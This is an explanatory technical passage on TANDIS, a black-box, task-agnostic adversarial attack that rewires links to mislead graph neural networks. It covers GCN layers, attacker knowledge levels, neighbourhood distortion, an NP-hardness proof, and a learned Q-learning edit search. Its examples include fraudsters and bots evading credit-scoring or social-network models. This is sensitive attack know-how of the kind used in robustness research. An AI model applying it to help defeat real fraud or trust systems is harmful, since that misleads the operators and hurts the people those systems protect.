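# Black-box attacks on graph neural networks without knowledge of the model or the task

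## Graph neural networks and what an attacker may know

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each node of a graph from the features of the node and its neighbours. The vector is then used to predict something about the node, such as whether an account is fraudulent. GNNs suit data about linked objects, such as users and their friendships, bank customers and their payments, or proteins and their interactions.

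Because a GNN's prediction for a node depends on the node's neighbours, anyone who controls links near the node has some control over the prediction. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of fraudsters who fake connections with several high-credit customers to get past a credit-scoring system. This is an adversarial attack, a small, deliberate change to the input that makes a network err. Most published attacks on GNNs require the attacker to know something about the network or what it predicts. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, asked whether that knowledge is necessary and proposed TANDIS, an attack that disrupts a node's surroundings in the graph without it. Whether attackers need this knowledge matters to anyone who hopes to protect a model by keeping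 it secret.

### Citation graphs and node classification

Much of the evidence comes from citation graphs. In Cora, each node is a research paper, and a link joins two papers if one cites the other. A paper's features record which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. Each paper's label is its subject, and *A Graph Convolutional Network Composition Framework for Semi-supervised Classification* (2020) lists the seven subjects: case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory. CiteSeer is a similar graph of computer science papers, and PubMed covers papers on diabetes.

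| Graph | Papers | Links | Average links per paper | Word features | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 | 1,433 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2.8 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.5 | 500 | 3 |

Node classification means predicting a label for each node when only a few labels are known. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per subject (140 in total for the Cora citation network) and tested on 1,000 others.

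The column of averages shows that these graphs are sparse, so a few edits are a large change for a typical node. An attacker's budget is the largest number of links it may add or delete. With a budget of five, an attacker could cut an average Cora paper off from the graph entirely and have an edit left, provided all the paper's links were within reach.

### How a layer works

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the usual reference model. It consists of layers, and each layer updates the vectors of all nodes at once:

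$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's vector at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the raw features. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ adds a link from every node to itself, so that the node's own vector stays in the mixture. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of links plus one. Training adjusts the weights $W^{(l)}$, which are the same for every node. The function $\sigma$ is non-linear and typically turns negative numbers into zero.

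The product $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ is the model's graph filter, the matrix by which it mixes the features of connected nodes. Its effect is easier to follow for a single node $v$:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}}\; h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

The sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours, and $\tilde{d}_u$ is the number of links of $u$ plus one. The layer multiplies this weighted sum of their vectors by the learned weights and applies $\sigma$.

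If a paper has four links and each of its neighbours also has four, each of the five vectors in the mixture, including the paper's own, gets a weight of 1/5. If an attacker then adds a false link to a sixth paper, which also had four links, the sixth paper's vector gets a weight of 1/6 and the weights on the four genuine neighbours fall to about 0.18. Roughly a sixth of the mixture now comes from a paper that the attacker picked, even though the model's learned weights have not changed.

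One layer mixes in only the direct neighbours. By the second layer, the neighbours' vectors already include information from their own neighbours, so the node's new vector depends on everything within two links. In general, $k$ layers reach the $k$-hop neighbourhood, which consists of the node itself and all nodes within $k$ links of it. Kipf and Welling's standard model has two layers. An attacker cannot affect a $k$-layer model's prediction for a target node by changing a link between two nodes that are both more than $k$ hops from the target.

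Mixing helps because papers tend to cite papers on the same subject, so the neighbours' words are additional evidence about a paper's label. The tendency of linked nodes to share a label is called homophily. In a heterophilous graph, linked nodes usually have different labels, as might happen where fraudsters deal mostly with honest customers. On Cora, Kipf and Welling report 81.5% accuracy for their GCN, against 55.1% for a network that uses the papers' words alone. An attack can lower accuracy by more than this 26-point gain, because a false link supplies wrong evidence to a model that has learned to rely on links.

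### Other victims and other tasks

The victim model is the trained network whose predictions the attacker wants to spoil. An attacker who does not know its type must consider designs other than the GCN. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which randomly samples a fixed number of a node's neighbours, combines their vectors into one and joins the result to the node's own vector. It can do this even for nodes that were absent during training. The graph attention network (GAT), from *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), learns how much weight to give each neighbour, whereas the GCN fixes the weights by counting links. The position-aware P-GNN, from *Position-aware Graph Neural Networks* (You, Ying and Leskovec, 2019), computes a node's vector from its distances to randomly chosen sets of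 "anchor" nodes anywhere in the graph.

GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT all gather information hop by hop. Leaving features aside, such a model gives two nodes the same vector if their surroundings look the same, however far apart they are, as You and colleagues point out. P-GNN can tell such nodes apart. An attack that works on the first three models may only exploit what they have in common, so P-GNN is a harder test of whether the attack works without knowledge of the model. Sharma and colleagues attack all four models and GNNGuard, a GNN built to withstand tampering with its training data.

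Sharma et al. also attack three tasks: node classification, link prediction and pairwise node classification. In link prediction, the model estimates whether two nodes have a link that the data do not show, as in friend recommendation on a social network. In pairwise node classification, the model decides whether two nodes have the same label, without naming the label. You et al. used this task because it still makes sense on a new graph, where "community 3" need not correspond to anything in the old one. For both pair tasks, Sharma et al. use as many positive pairs as negative ones, so random guessing would score 50%. To attack a pair, they pick one of its two nodes as the target.

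A single graph can serve all three tasks. A social network might use the same links to recommend friends, tag users by interest and group similar accounts. An outsider who edits those links would not know which prediction will become less accurate. An attack is task-agnostic if the attacker chooses it without knowing what the model predicts.

### When the attacker acts, and against whom

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input graph after training, so the model's weights stay the same. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it, so that training produces the wrong weights.

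Researchers disagree somewhat about whether evasion or poisoning is the more practical threat. Sharma and colleagues consider evasion easier. They give the example of Facebook, where someone can run bots that send friend requests to well-chosen users far more easily than they can interfere with the training process. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, call poisoning "often more practical" because in many graph tasks, including those on citation graphs, the nodes to be classified are already part of the graph during training. Much seems to depend on how often the operator retrains. If a company retrains every night on the current graph, fake friendships that evade the model during the day become training data that night.

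Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack is meant to spoil the prediction for one node or a few, while an untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Jin and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks, which alter the target's own links or features, and influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes. TANDIS is a targeted evasion attack. Sharma and colleagues attack each test node separately, with a fresh budget every time, and then average the results. If accuracy halves with a budget of ten edits, that means ten edits for each node, not ten for the whole graph.

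### Levels of knowledge

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, sort attacks by what the attacker can get hold of. Their scheme has five levels:

| Level | Parameters (trained weights) | Architecture | Labels | Queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Grey-box | no | limited | yes | no |
| Query-based black-box | no | no | no | yes |
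| Restricted black-box | no | limited | no | no |
| Strict black-box | no | no | no | no |

A white-box attacker can calculate which edit does the most damage. Few people consider this setting realistic, but it shows the worst case. A grey-box attacker has labels, so it can train a surrogate model to stand in for the hidden victim and attack the surrogate in the hope that the damage carries over. An attacker with queries can try an edit and see what the model returns. At the restricted level, the attacker has neither labels nor queries but knows roughly what family of model to expect. Xu and colleagues place GF-Attack, a rival of TANDIS, at this level. The last row is their own contribution, and they place an attack named STACK in it. TANDIS also belongs in that row.

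None of these columns records whether the attacker knows the *task*, but a table by Sharma and colleagues does. The two schemes are not fully consistent. RL-S2V is an attack that learns from the victim's responses which links to change. Xu and colleagues cite it as an example of the query-based level, where the attacker has no labels, but Sharma and colleagues list it as an attack that needs them.

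The bigger nuisance is the term "black-box" itself, which means different things to different authors:

- For Jin and colleagues, a black-box attacker has neither parameters nor training labels but can see the graph and the features and can query the model.
- Dai and colleagues use the term for any attack made without the parameters, even if the attacker has the labels. Nettack and Metattack, two well-known attacks that train surrogates on real labels, therefore count as black-box in their survey and as grey-box in that of Jin and colleagues.
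- Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, mean an attacker who queries the model again and again and receives its confidence in every label, which is far more than a bare answer.

So a headline such as "black-box attack succeeds" conveys very little until one knows which columns of the table the attacker has filled in.

### What ignorance leaves the attacker

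Even in the strictest setting, the attacker must be able to see the graph and change links near the target. STACK uses the full adjacency matrix, while TANDIS uses the links around its target and beyond. TANDIS also uses node features as input to the network that chooses its edits. Sharma and colleagues model the attacker's ability to change links with a set of accessible nodes, which might be colluding bots or users with public profiles, and allow edits only among those nodes and the target.

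Despite its name, the strict setting is not more restrictive in every respect. The attacker in the paper by Wang and colleagues can query the model, but the only links they are assumed to know are the target's own, which is natural if the target is the attacker's own account. The strict attacker cannot query the model but needs to see much more of the graph. Which attacker is weaker depends on whether the model or the graph is better hidden.

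Xu and colleagues defend their setting with the example of a commercial bank that runs a credit-risk model on its lending network. Only the bank's staff use the model. Customers who want to raise their scores dishonestly cannot learn its type, have no labels and cannot submit queries. Where queries are possible, Xu and colleagues expect defenders to notice and block them. This is a persuasive argument against assuming queries, but the lending network is presumably as confidential as the model, so it is unclear how a customer would see it. The setting fits better where the links are public and the model is not, as with citations or follower lists on a social network.

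Other researchers consider different deployments. Wang and colleagues note that many companies sell access to their models through a programming interface, so anyone can query them. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, still call the untargeted grey-box setting "particularly realistic and challenging", with an attacker who typically knows the architecture and the training data but not the trained parameters. They offer little argument for this description. The setting is plausible where an operator trains a published architecture on public data, but much less so for the bank.

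The setting also affects what a result can prove. If an attack works without the model, the labels or queries, withholding them is not enough to keep a system safe, as Sharma and colleagues conclude from their experiments. The operator learns little when such an attack fails, since the next attacker may know more.

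## Neighbourhood distortion and the proof that maximising it is hard

An attacker without the model, the labels or the model's answers still needs some quantity to maximise when choosing which links to change. Sharma and colleagues propose neighbourhood distortion, which is the change in the set of nodes around the target. They first posted their paper in December 2021 and called the attack GRAND. In the version they published in 2023 at AAAI, a large AI conference, they renamed it TANDIS, for "Targeted Attack via Neighborhood DIStortion", but the method is essentially the same.

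### An objective the attacker cannot compute

The formal problem starts from a graph $G$ with features on its nodes. The attacker has a target node $t$ and a budget $B$, and may change links only among the accessible nodes and the target. The task is to find the edited graph on which the model does worst at the target:

$$\min_{G'} \; P_M(t, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(G, G') \le B$$

Here $G'$ is the edited graph, and $d(G, G')$ is the number of links that differ between the two graphs. $P_M(t, G')$ measures how well the model $M$ performs on $t$. For node classification, it could be 1 if the predicted label is right and 0 otherwise. Features stay fixed. The formulation has no separate edits for adding or removing nodes, because cutting all of a node's links has the same effect as removing it.

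The attacker knows neither $M$ nor $P$, so cannot compute the quantity to be minimised for any candidate edit. Sharma and colleagues therefore replace it with a surrogate, the target's $k$-hop neighbourhood, which depends only on the graph. They reason that a GCN, GraphSAGE or GAT computes the target's vector from this neighbourhood, while a model like P-GNN gives similar vectors to nearby nodes, which tend to share neighbours.

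They write that the original problem "may now be reduced to" maximising distortion. In complexity theory, a reduction is a proof that a solution to one problem yields a solution to another. They give no such proof, but justify the substitution with a plausible argument about how GNNs work. Whether distortion causes wrong predictions has to be tested empirically.

### Distortion as a Jaccard distance

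Let $N$ be the target's $k$-hop neighbourhood in the original graph and $N'$ its $k$-hop neighbourhood after the edits. Distortion is the Jaccard distance between the two sets:

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}$$

Neighbourhood distortion is the share of nodes in either neighbourhood that are not in both. It is 0 if the neighbourhoods are the same. It can approach 1 but never reach it, because the target is always in both neighbourhoods.

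Maximising distortion is easy when $k=1$, because each deletion at the target removes exactly one node from the neighbourhood and each addition brings in exactly one. For example, a target with four links has a one-hop neighbourhood of five nodes. Two deletions give a distortion of $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$, and two additions give $1 - 5/7 \approx 0.29$. Deletions always increase distortion more than additions do, so the attacker should delete links while any are available and use the rest of the budget for additions.

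With $k=2$, a single link can raise distortion a lot or hardly at all. Suppose the target's two-hop neighbourhood has 20 nodes, and the attacker links the target to a node with 60 other neighbours, where neither the node nor its neighbours were already in the neighbourhood. This link adds 61 nodes and raises distortion to $1 - 20/81 \approx 0.75$. A link to a node whose neighbours are all in the neighbourhood already adds at most one node.

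How much distortion an edit adds also depends on the other edits. Suppose the target $t$ is linked to two nodes, $u$ and $v$, which are both linked to the same eight nodes. The two-hop neighbourhood of $t$ then has 11 members: $t$, $u$, $v$ and the eight. If the attacker deletes $t$–$v$, only $v$ drops out, because the eight shared nodes are still two links away through $u$. Distortion is $1/11$. If the attacker then deletes $t$–$u$, $t$ is alone and distortion rises to $10/11$, so the second deletion adds $9/11$.

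### Why the best edits may not look good one at a time

The obvious way to spend a budget is greedily: make the single edit that raises distortion most, then the best edit given that one, and so on. There is a well-known condition under which this works. A function $h$ of a set is submodular if an element adds less, or at least no more, to a larger set than to a smaller one:

$$h(X \cup \{e\}) - h(X) \;\ge\; h(Y \cup \{e\}) - h(Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y \text{ and } e \notin Y$$

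This property is the law of diminishing returns. A function is monotone if adding an element never lowers its value. For functions with both properties, greedy selection under a budget achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Sharma and colleagues cite Nemhauser and Wolsey for this guarantee.

Distortion is not a submodular function of the set of edits, because an edit can add more distortion after another edit than it does alone. In the example above, deleting $t$–$u$ adds $1/11$ to the distortion on its own and $9/11$ once $t$–$v$ has been deleted.

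A small change to the example makes greedy search perform badly. If $t$ has a third neighbour, $p$, whose only other link is to a node $q$, the two-hop neighbourhood has 13 members. With a budget of two, a greedy attacker first deletes $t$–$p$, which removes both $p$ and $q$, because deleting $t$–$u$ or $t$–$v$ would remove only one node. The second edit can remove only one more node, so the total distortion is $3/13$. Deleting $t$–$u$ and $t$–$v$ would have given $10/13$. Greedy search therefore reaches 30% of the optimum, and it would reach less than 1% if $u$ and $v$ shared 800 nodes instead of eight.

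Because distortion is neither monotone nor submodular, Sharma and colleagues conclude that greedy algorithms with the $1-1/e$ guarantee do not apply to their problem. This is right in general, but the guarantee still holds if every edit adds a link at the target. An added link from $t$ to a node $a$ brings in $a$ and everything within $k-1$ links of $a$. No original member leaves, and if two links bring in some of the same nodes, the later link adds fewer new ones. Distortion is then $1 - |N|/|N'|$, which rises more and more slowly as $N'$ grows, so it is both monotone and submodular.

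The simplest case is an isolated target, where distortion is $1 - 1/|N'|$. If the best possible links would bring in 20 nodes, greedy search brings in at least 13, which gives a distortion of at least 0.93, compared with the optimum of 0.95. The exception covers some realistic attackers, such as someone who runs bots that befriend the target, who can add links but cannot delete the target's genuine friendships.

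Losing the guarantee need not make greedy search bad in practice, either. In a comparison on ten target nodes each from Cora and CiteSeer, Sharma and colleagues found that greedy edits lowered accuracy more than those of TANDIS's own learned search, though they took over 10,000 times as long to find. (Both methods used an approximation of distortion rather than the Jaccard distance itself.)

### An edit that undoes another

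Distortion is not monotone either. In the path $t$–$u$–$w$ with $k=2$, all three nodes are in the neighbourhood of the target $t$. Deleting the link $t$–$u$ leaves $t$ alone, and distortion is $2/3$. If the attacker then adds the link $t$–$w$, the graph becomes the path $t$–$w$–$u$, all three nodes are again within two links of $t$, and distortion falls to 0.

This measure can also miss changes that would generally alter a GNN's output. In this example, the two edits replace the target's only neighbour with a different one, but the measure shows no change. In a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function, the weight of $u$'s features in the target's vector falls from 0.34 to 0.17, and that of $w$'s features rises from 0.17 to 0.34. If $u$ is a paper on the target's subject and $w$ is not, that swap might well change the prediction.

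Distortion depends only on which nodes are within $k$ links of each other, not on their exact distance, the number of routes between them or their features. Linking a paper on genetic algorithms to another on the same topic can raise distortion as much as linking it to one on probabilistic methods, although the second link seems much more likely to mislead a classifier. An attacker who maximises distortion may therefore choose harmless edits over harmful ones.

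The distortion also depends on $k$. With $k=1$, the same rewiring of the path has a distortion of $2/3$, because $w$ has replaced $u$ as the direct neighbour. The attacker must choose $k$ without knowing how many layers the victim model has. Sharma and colleagues measure distortion with a two-layer network in their experiments, which is a sensible guess because many standard models have two layers.

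These two small examples also fill a gap in the published argument. In their appendix, Sharma and colleagues treat distortion as a function of the set of *nodes* in the new neighbourhood, and add nodes one by one. Adding an original member lowers distortion and adding an outsider raises it, so the function is not monotone. The reduction from adding an original member is smaller when the new neighbourhood already contains many outsiders, so the function is not submodular either.

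This is correct for nodes, but the attacker chooses links, and one link can bring in or remove many nodes at once. Distortion can be submodular over links even though it is not submodular over nodes, as happens when the attacker only adds links at the target. The theorem is still true for edits in general, as the shared neighbours and the three-node path show.

### The reduction from Set Cover

The failure of greedy search does not rule out another algorithm that finds the best edits quickly. Sharma and colleagues prove that maximising distortion is NP-hard even for $k=2$, by showing that a fast algorithm for it would also solve Set Cover, a classic hard problem, quickly.

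Given a list of $n$ elements, a collection of subsets of that list and a number $r$, the Set Cover problem is to decide whether some $r$ of the subsets together contain every element. For instance, suppose an office has to cover five languages and can hire two of three translators. Ana speaks languages 1, 2 and 3, Ben speaks 3 and 4, and Cleo speaks 4 and 5. Hiring Ana and Cleo covers all five. With thousands of translators and languages, nobody knows a method that is always fast.

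The reduction turns any such puzzle into a graph with a target to attack:

1. Draw one node for each subset (translator) and one for each element (language), and link each subset to the elements it contains.
2. Add a target node $t$ with no links.
3. Make the subset nodes the only accessible ones, and set the budget to $r$.
4. Ask for the edits that maximise the distortion of $t$'s two-hop neighbourhood.

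Linking $t$ to a subset node brings that node into the neighbourhood, along with all the elements in the subset, which are now two links away. The attacker therefore wants the $r$ subsets that together cover the most elements. The attacker cannot delete any link in the original graph, because each one ends at an inaccessible element node.

The appendix contains a slip at this point. Sharma and colleagues take the neighbourhood $N$ of the isolated target to be empty and say that maximising distortion is then the same as maximising the size of the new neighbourhood $N'$. But if $N$ is empty, so is its overlap with $N'$, and the Jaccard distance is exactly 1 after *any* addition. Every choice of translators would be equally good, and the solution to the distortion problem would give no information about Set Cover.

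The repair is to count the target as a member of its own neighbourhood. This is also the natural reading of the paper's main text, which measures distance by the shortest path, since a node is zero links away from itself. Then $N = \{t\}$, the overlap is always one node, and distortion is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{1}{|N'|}$$

which does grow with the size of the new neighbourhood. In the translator example, the two conventions give these results:

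| Translators linked to $t$ | Languages covered | Size of $N'$, with $t$ | Distortion if $t$ counts | Distortion if $t$ does not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cleo | 5 | 8 | 7/8 | 1 |
| Ana and Ben | 4 | 7 | 6/7 | 1 |
| Ben and Cleo | 3 | 6 | 5/6 | 1 |

The new neighbourhood can have at most $1 + r + n$ members: the target, $r$ subset nodes and all $n$ elements. It reaches this size only if the chosen subsets form a cover. Linking two subset nodes to each other does not help, because it adds at most one more subset node and none of that node's elements, which would be three links from $t$. So an attacker who reaches the maximum has found a cover, and if a cover exists, the attacker can reach the maximum.

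If the target $t$ is not counted in its own neighbourhood, the proof can still be repaired by giving $t$ a permanent link to one extra node that the attacker cannot access. The overlap is then that single node, and the formula is the same. The theorem therefore holds under either convention, although the printed proof depends on which one is used.

The general problem allows edits between any two accessible nodes, whereas TANDIS only adds or deletes links at the target. This restriction makes the search much smaller, but the problem is still NP-hard in the worst case because all the useful edits in the proof's construction are links at the target.

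### How much hardness there is in practice

Maximising neighbourhood distortion is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that always found the maximum in time polynomial in the size of the graph would also give fast algorithms for Set Cover and thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The result applies to exact maximisation in the worst case, with budgets that may grow with the graph. The attacker's problem becomes easier if any of these conditions is relaxed.

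Small budgets are the clearest case. On Cora, with its 2,708 papers, an attacker who edits only links at the target has 2,707 possible single edits, and a computer can try them all almost at once. The number of combinations then rises steeply:

| Budget | Combinations of edits at the target | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,707 | 0.003 seconds |
| 2 | 3.7 million | 4 seconds |
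| 3 | 3.3 billion | 55 minutes |
| 5 | $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ | 38 years |

Brute force takes polynomial time for any fixed budget, but 38 years for one node is impractical. Greedy search with a budget of five examines only about 13,500 candidates. If the attacker could edit links between any two nodes of Cora, there would be 3.7 million candidates for a single edit and about $5 \times 10^{30}$ combinations of five.

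Dey and Medya (2020), in *Manipulating Node Similarity Measures in Networks*, studied a related problem: how members of a covert network might delete links to hide which of them are similar. Sourav Medya is also one of the inventors of TANDIS. Both methods start from Jaccard similarity, but Dey and Medya compare the direct neighbours of two different nodes, while TANDIS compares one node's neighbourhood before and after an attack. All three versions of Dey and Medya's problem are NP-hard.

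One version of the problem is to find at most $b$ link deletions that leave certain pairs of nodes with no common neighbours. Dey and Medya give an exact algorithm whose running time grows as $1.2738^b$ plus $b$ times the number of links. With 20 deletions, the exponential term is only about 126. They also give a fast method that never deletes more than twice as many links as necessary. The problem is NP-hard, but that would give investigators little protection against a covert network.

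Distortion seems to be harder than that. Dey and Medya show that another version, in which each pair may keep up to a certain number of common neighbours, is W[2]-hard. Theorists expect that no exact algorithm for such a problem can confine the faster-than-polynomial growth in its running time to the budget. Set Cover is also W[2]-hard with respect to the number of subsets to pick, and the reduction above turns that number directly into the attacker's budget, so distortion is W[2]-hard with respect to the budget.

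The problem also remains hard when there are few targets, since the graph built from Set Cover has only one. By contrast, all three of Dey and Medya's problems become tractable when there are only a few pairs to hide.

Even so, worst-case hardness does not guarantee that any particular node is hard to attack. Hard instances need many candidate links whose effects overlap in complicated ways, which a typical node in a sparse graph does not have. Suppose an average Cora paper has four links, all within the attacker's reach, and 30 papers in its two-hop neighbourhood. Deleting the four links requires no search and gives a distortion of $29/30$, or about 0.97, so a clever search could gain almost nothing more.

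The attacker also does not need the maximum, because a set of edits that is far from optimal may be enough to change a prediction. The theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that finds such sets most of the time. It also covers only neighbourhood distortion, which is a surrogate for fooling the classifier. Finding the edits that most distort a neighbourhood could be hard on a graph where one well-placed link is enough to fool the classifier.

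## How the edits are searched for

TANDIS searches for edits greedily rather than looking for the best possible set. The attacker trains one neural network to turn distortion into a graded score, and a second to predict which edits will raise that score most over several steps. The idea of training a network to make the choices in a greedy search goes back to *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (2017), which applied it to three graph problems and found that the learned rules still worked on graphs much larger than those in training.

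### An embedding from random walks

The network behind the score is a graph isomorphism network (GIN). Its output is an embedding, a set of vectors (one per node) in which nodes that are close in the graph should have similar vectors. Each layer updates the vector of a node $v$ as follows:

$$h_v^{(i)} = \mathrm{MLP}\left((1+\epsilon^{(i)})\,h_v^{(i-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(i-1)}\right)$$

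The layer multiplies $v$'s current vector by $1+\epsilon$, adds the vectors of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$ and passes the sum through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary neural network. Training sets $\epsilon$ separately for each layer. A GIN does not scale the neighbours' vectors by link counts, as a GCN does.

The GIN's input for each node is a list of zeros with a single 1 at that node's position, rather than the paper's words. Cora has 2,708 papers, so each list has 2,708 numbers. Multiplying a list by a weight matrix picks out one row of the matrix, so in effect each paper has its own trainable vector. Sharma and colleagues use two layers and vectors of 16 numbers.

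Training needs no labels. It relies on random walks, which move from node to node along randomly chosen links. The attacker starts ten walks at each node, each of length 20. Two nodes that come close together on a walk form a positive pair, and a node on the walk forms a negative pair with a node $w$ drawn at random. For a positive pair $u$ and $v$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(Z_u \cdot Z_v) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\log \sigma(-Z_u \cdot Z_w)\right]$$

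Here $Z$ is a node's final vector, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average over the random nodes. The loss is low when the dot product is large for nodes that share a walk and strongly negative for random pairs. The first term is about 0.05 when the dot product of the vectors for $u$ and $v$ is 3, and about 3.05 when it is −3.

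This training only loosely matches the neighbourhood that the attacker wants to distort. Sharma et al. chose a context size of ten, so nodes several steps apart on a walk can form a positive pair, although the target neighbourhood stops at two hops. The loss also depends on dot products, while the score uses straight-line distances. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 apart, but their dot product of 10 gives a low loss if they form a positive pair.

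Sharma and colleagues chose a GIN because it is as good at telling graphs apart as the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels. No network that gathers information hop by hop can do better. They reason that a GIN can therefore represent whatever an unknown victim model represents.

The theorem has limited relevance here because it concerns networks that cannot identify individual nodes, whereas this GIN starts from node identities. An average of four neighbours' inputs would still identify those nodes, so adding instead of averaging gains little in the first layer. The argument also does not extend to P-GNN, which can separate nodes that hop-by-hop models cannot. Only the attack's effectiveness can justify using the GIN.

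### The smooth score

Once the GIN is trained, the attacker can run it on any edited version of the graph. Let $N$ be the target's neighbourhood before the edits and $N'$ its neighbourhood after them, and let $Z'$ be the vectors that the GIN computes on the edited graph. The smooth score is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{u \in N} \lVert Z'_t - Z'_u \rVert \;-\; \frac{1}{|N'|}\sum_{u \in N'} \lVert Z'_t - Z'_u \rVert$$

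The score is the target's mean distance to its old neighbourhood minus its mean distance to its new one. A high score means the target has moved away from the old neighbourhood and close to the new one. The new neighbours tend to be close because the GIN now adds their vectors to the target's.

Suppose the old neighbourhood consists of $t$, $a$ and $b$, and the edits replace $b$ with $x$. If $a$ and $x$ are now at distance 1 from the target and $b$ is at distance 3, the score is $4/3 - 2/3 = 2/3$. If $b$ were at distance 1.2 instead, the score would be only about 0.07. The Jaccard distance is 0.5 in both cases.

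If the neighbourhood has not changed, the two averages run over the same nodes and use the same vectors, so the score is exactly zero. This holds even if the edits have changed the vectors, because both distances are measured on the edited graph and any shift in the embedding cancels out. The smooth score therefore shares a weakness of the Jaccard distance. Changing the path $t$–$u$–$w$ to $t$–$w$–$u$ still gives a score of zero, although the target has a different direct neighbour.

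The two measures can also disagree completely, as they do when the target starts with no links. Its old neighbourhood then contains only itself, and the first average is zero. No added link can produce a positive score, whereas the Jaccard distance rises with every node added to the neighbourhood. The hardness proof uses such a target, so it does not apply to the smooth score as it stands. No target is isolated at the start of the experiments, because Sharma and colleagues keep only the largest connected piece of each graph, but an attack can later isolate a target by cutting all its links.

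### Q-learning

Q-learning is a method for making a series of choices when a choice may pay off only later. An agent (the program that chooses) is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the method estimates a number $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward that the agent will collect if it takes the action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

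$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The reward for the action is $r(s,a)$, the next state is $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An agent with accurate estimates only has to take the action with the highest $Q$.

Such estimates can help an attacker where plain greedy search fails. In the earlier example, the target $t$ has two neighbours, $u$ and $v$, that share eight other nodes, and a third neighbour, $p$, that leads only to $q$. The attacker may make two edits, and the reward for each is the increase in Jaccard distance. A greedy attacker deletes $t$–$p$ first because its immediate reward is 2/13, compared with 1/13 for $t$–$v$. With $\gamma = 1$, however, $Q$ is 3/13 for deleting $t$–$p$ and 10/13 for deleting $t$–$v$, because deleting $t$–$v$ allows the next edit to remove nine more nodes.

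A table of these values would need a row for every possible version of the graph. TANDIS instead uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates $Q$ from vectors that describe the state and the action. A two-layer GCN first computes a vector $\mu_v$ for each node from the node's features. The description of the state is the sum of these vectors over the target's current neighbourhood:

$$\mu_s = \sum_{v \in N_k(t)} \mu_v$$

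An action changes one link between the target and another node $v$. It deletes the link if it exists and adds it otherwise. The description of the action is $\mu_v$ followed by $\mu_t$, and a small network turns the two descriptions into a single number:

$$Q'(s,a) = w^{\top} \sigma\big(W\,[\mu_s;\, \mu_v;\, \mu_t]\big)$$

The semicolons denote concatenation, $w$ and $W$ are weights, and $\sigma$ is again a non-linear function. These vectors have no entry for whether the action adds or deletes a link, though this difference may matter a good deal for distortion. The network can distinguish additions from deletions only to the extent that linked and unlinked nodes have different vectors.

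### Rewards from one graph to the next

Sharma and colleagues describe the reward for an edit as its marginal gain in distortion. Their formula is slightly different. If $G_i$ is the graph before the edit and $G_{i+1}$ the graph after it, the reward is

$$r_i = \hat{\delta}(t, G_i, G_{i+1})$$

This compares each graph with the one just before it, not with the original. A true marginal gain would be the score of $G_{i+1}$ against the original minus the score of $G_i$ against the original. The two are equal for the first edit but can differ after that.

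An agent that maximises total reward may spend edits moving the target around without taking it far from where it began. Suppose the attacker deletes $t$–$u$ from the path $t$–$u$–$w$, where $t$ is the target, and this leaves $u$ and $w$ both at distance 3 from $t$ in the embedding. The reward is the mean distance to the old neighbourhood, $(0+3+3)/3 = 2$. The attacker then adds $t$–$w$, which brings $w$ to distance 0.5 and $u$ to distance 1, for a reward of −0.5. The total reward is 1.5, but the target has the same two-hop neighbourhood as at the start, so the score against the original graph is 0.

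Once the target has lost all its links, every new link earns a reward of zero or less under the formula, for the same reason that an isolated target cannot get a positive score. An attacker with a budget of ten could easily get into this position on a graph as sparse as Cora. Experiments would be needed to measure how often this happens and how much it reduces the damage from the attack.

### The training target and the exploration rule

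During training, the network's estimate for an edit moves towards a two-step return:

$$y = r_i + r_{i+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q'(s_{i+2}, a)$$

The first two terms are the rewards the agent received for this edit and the next one. The last term is the network's estimate of the value of the best edit after those. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between $y$ and $Q'(s_i, a_i)$.

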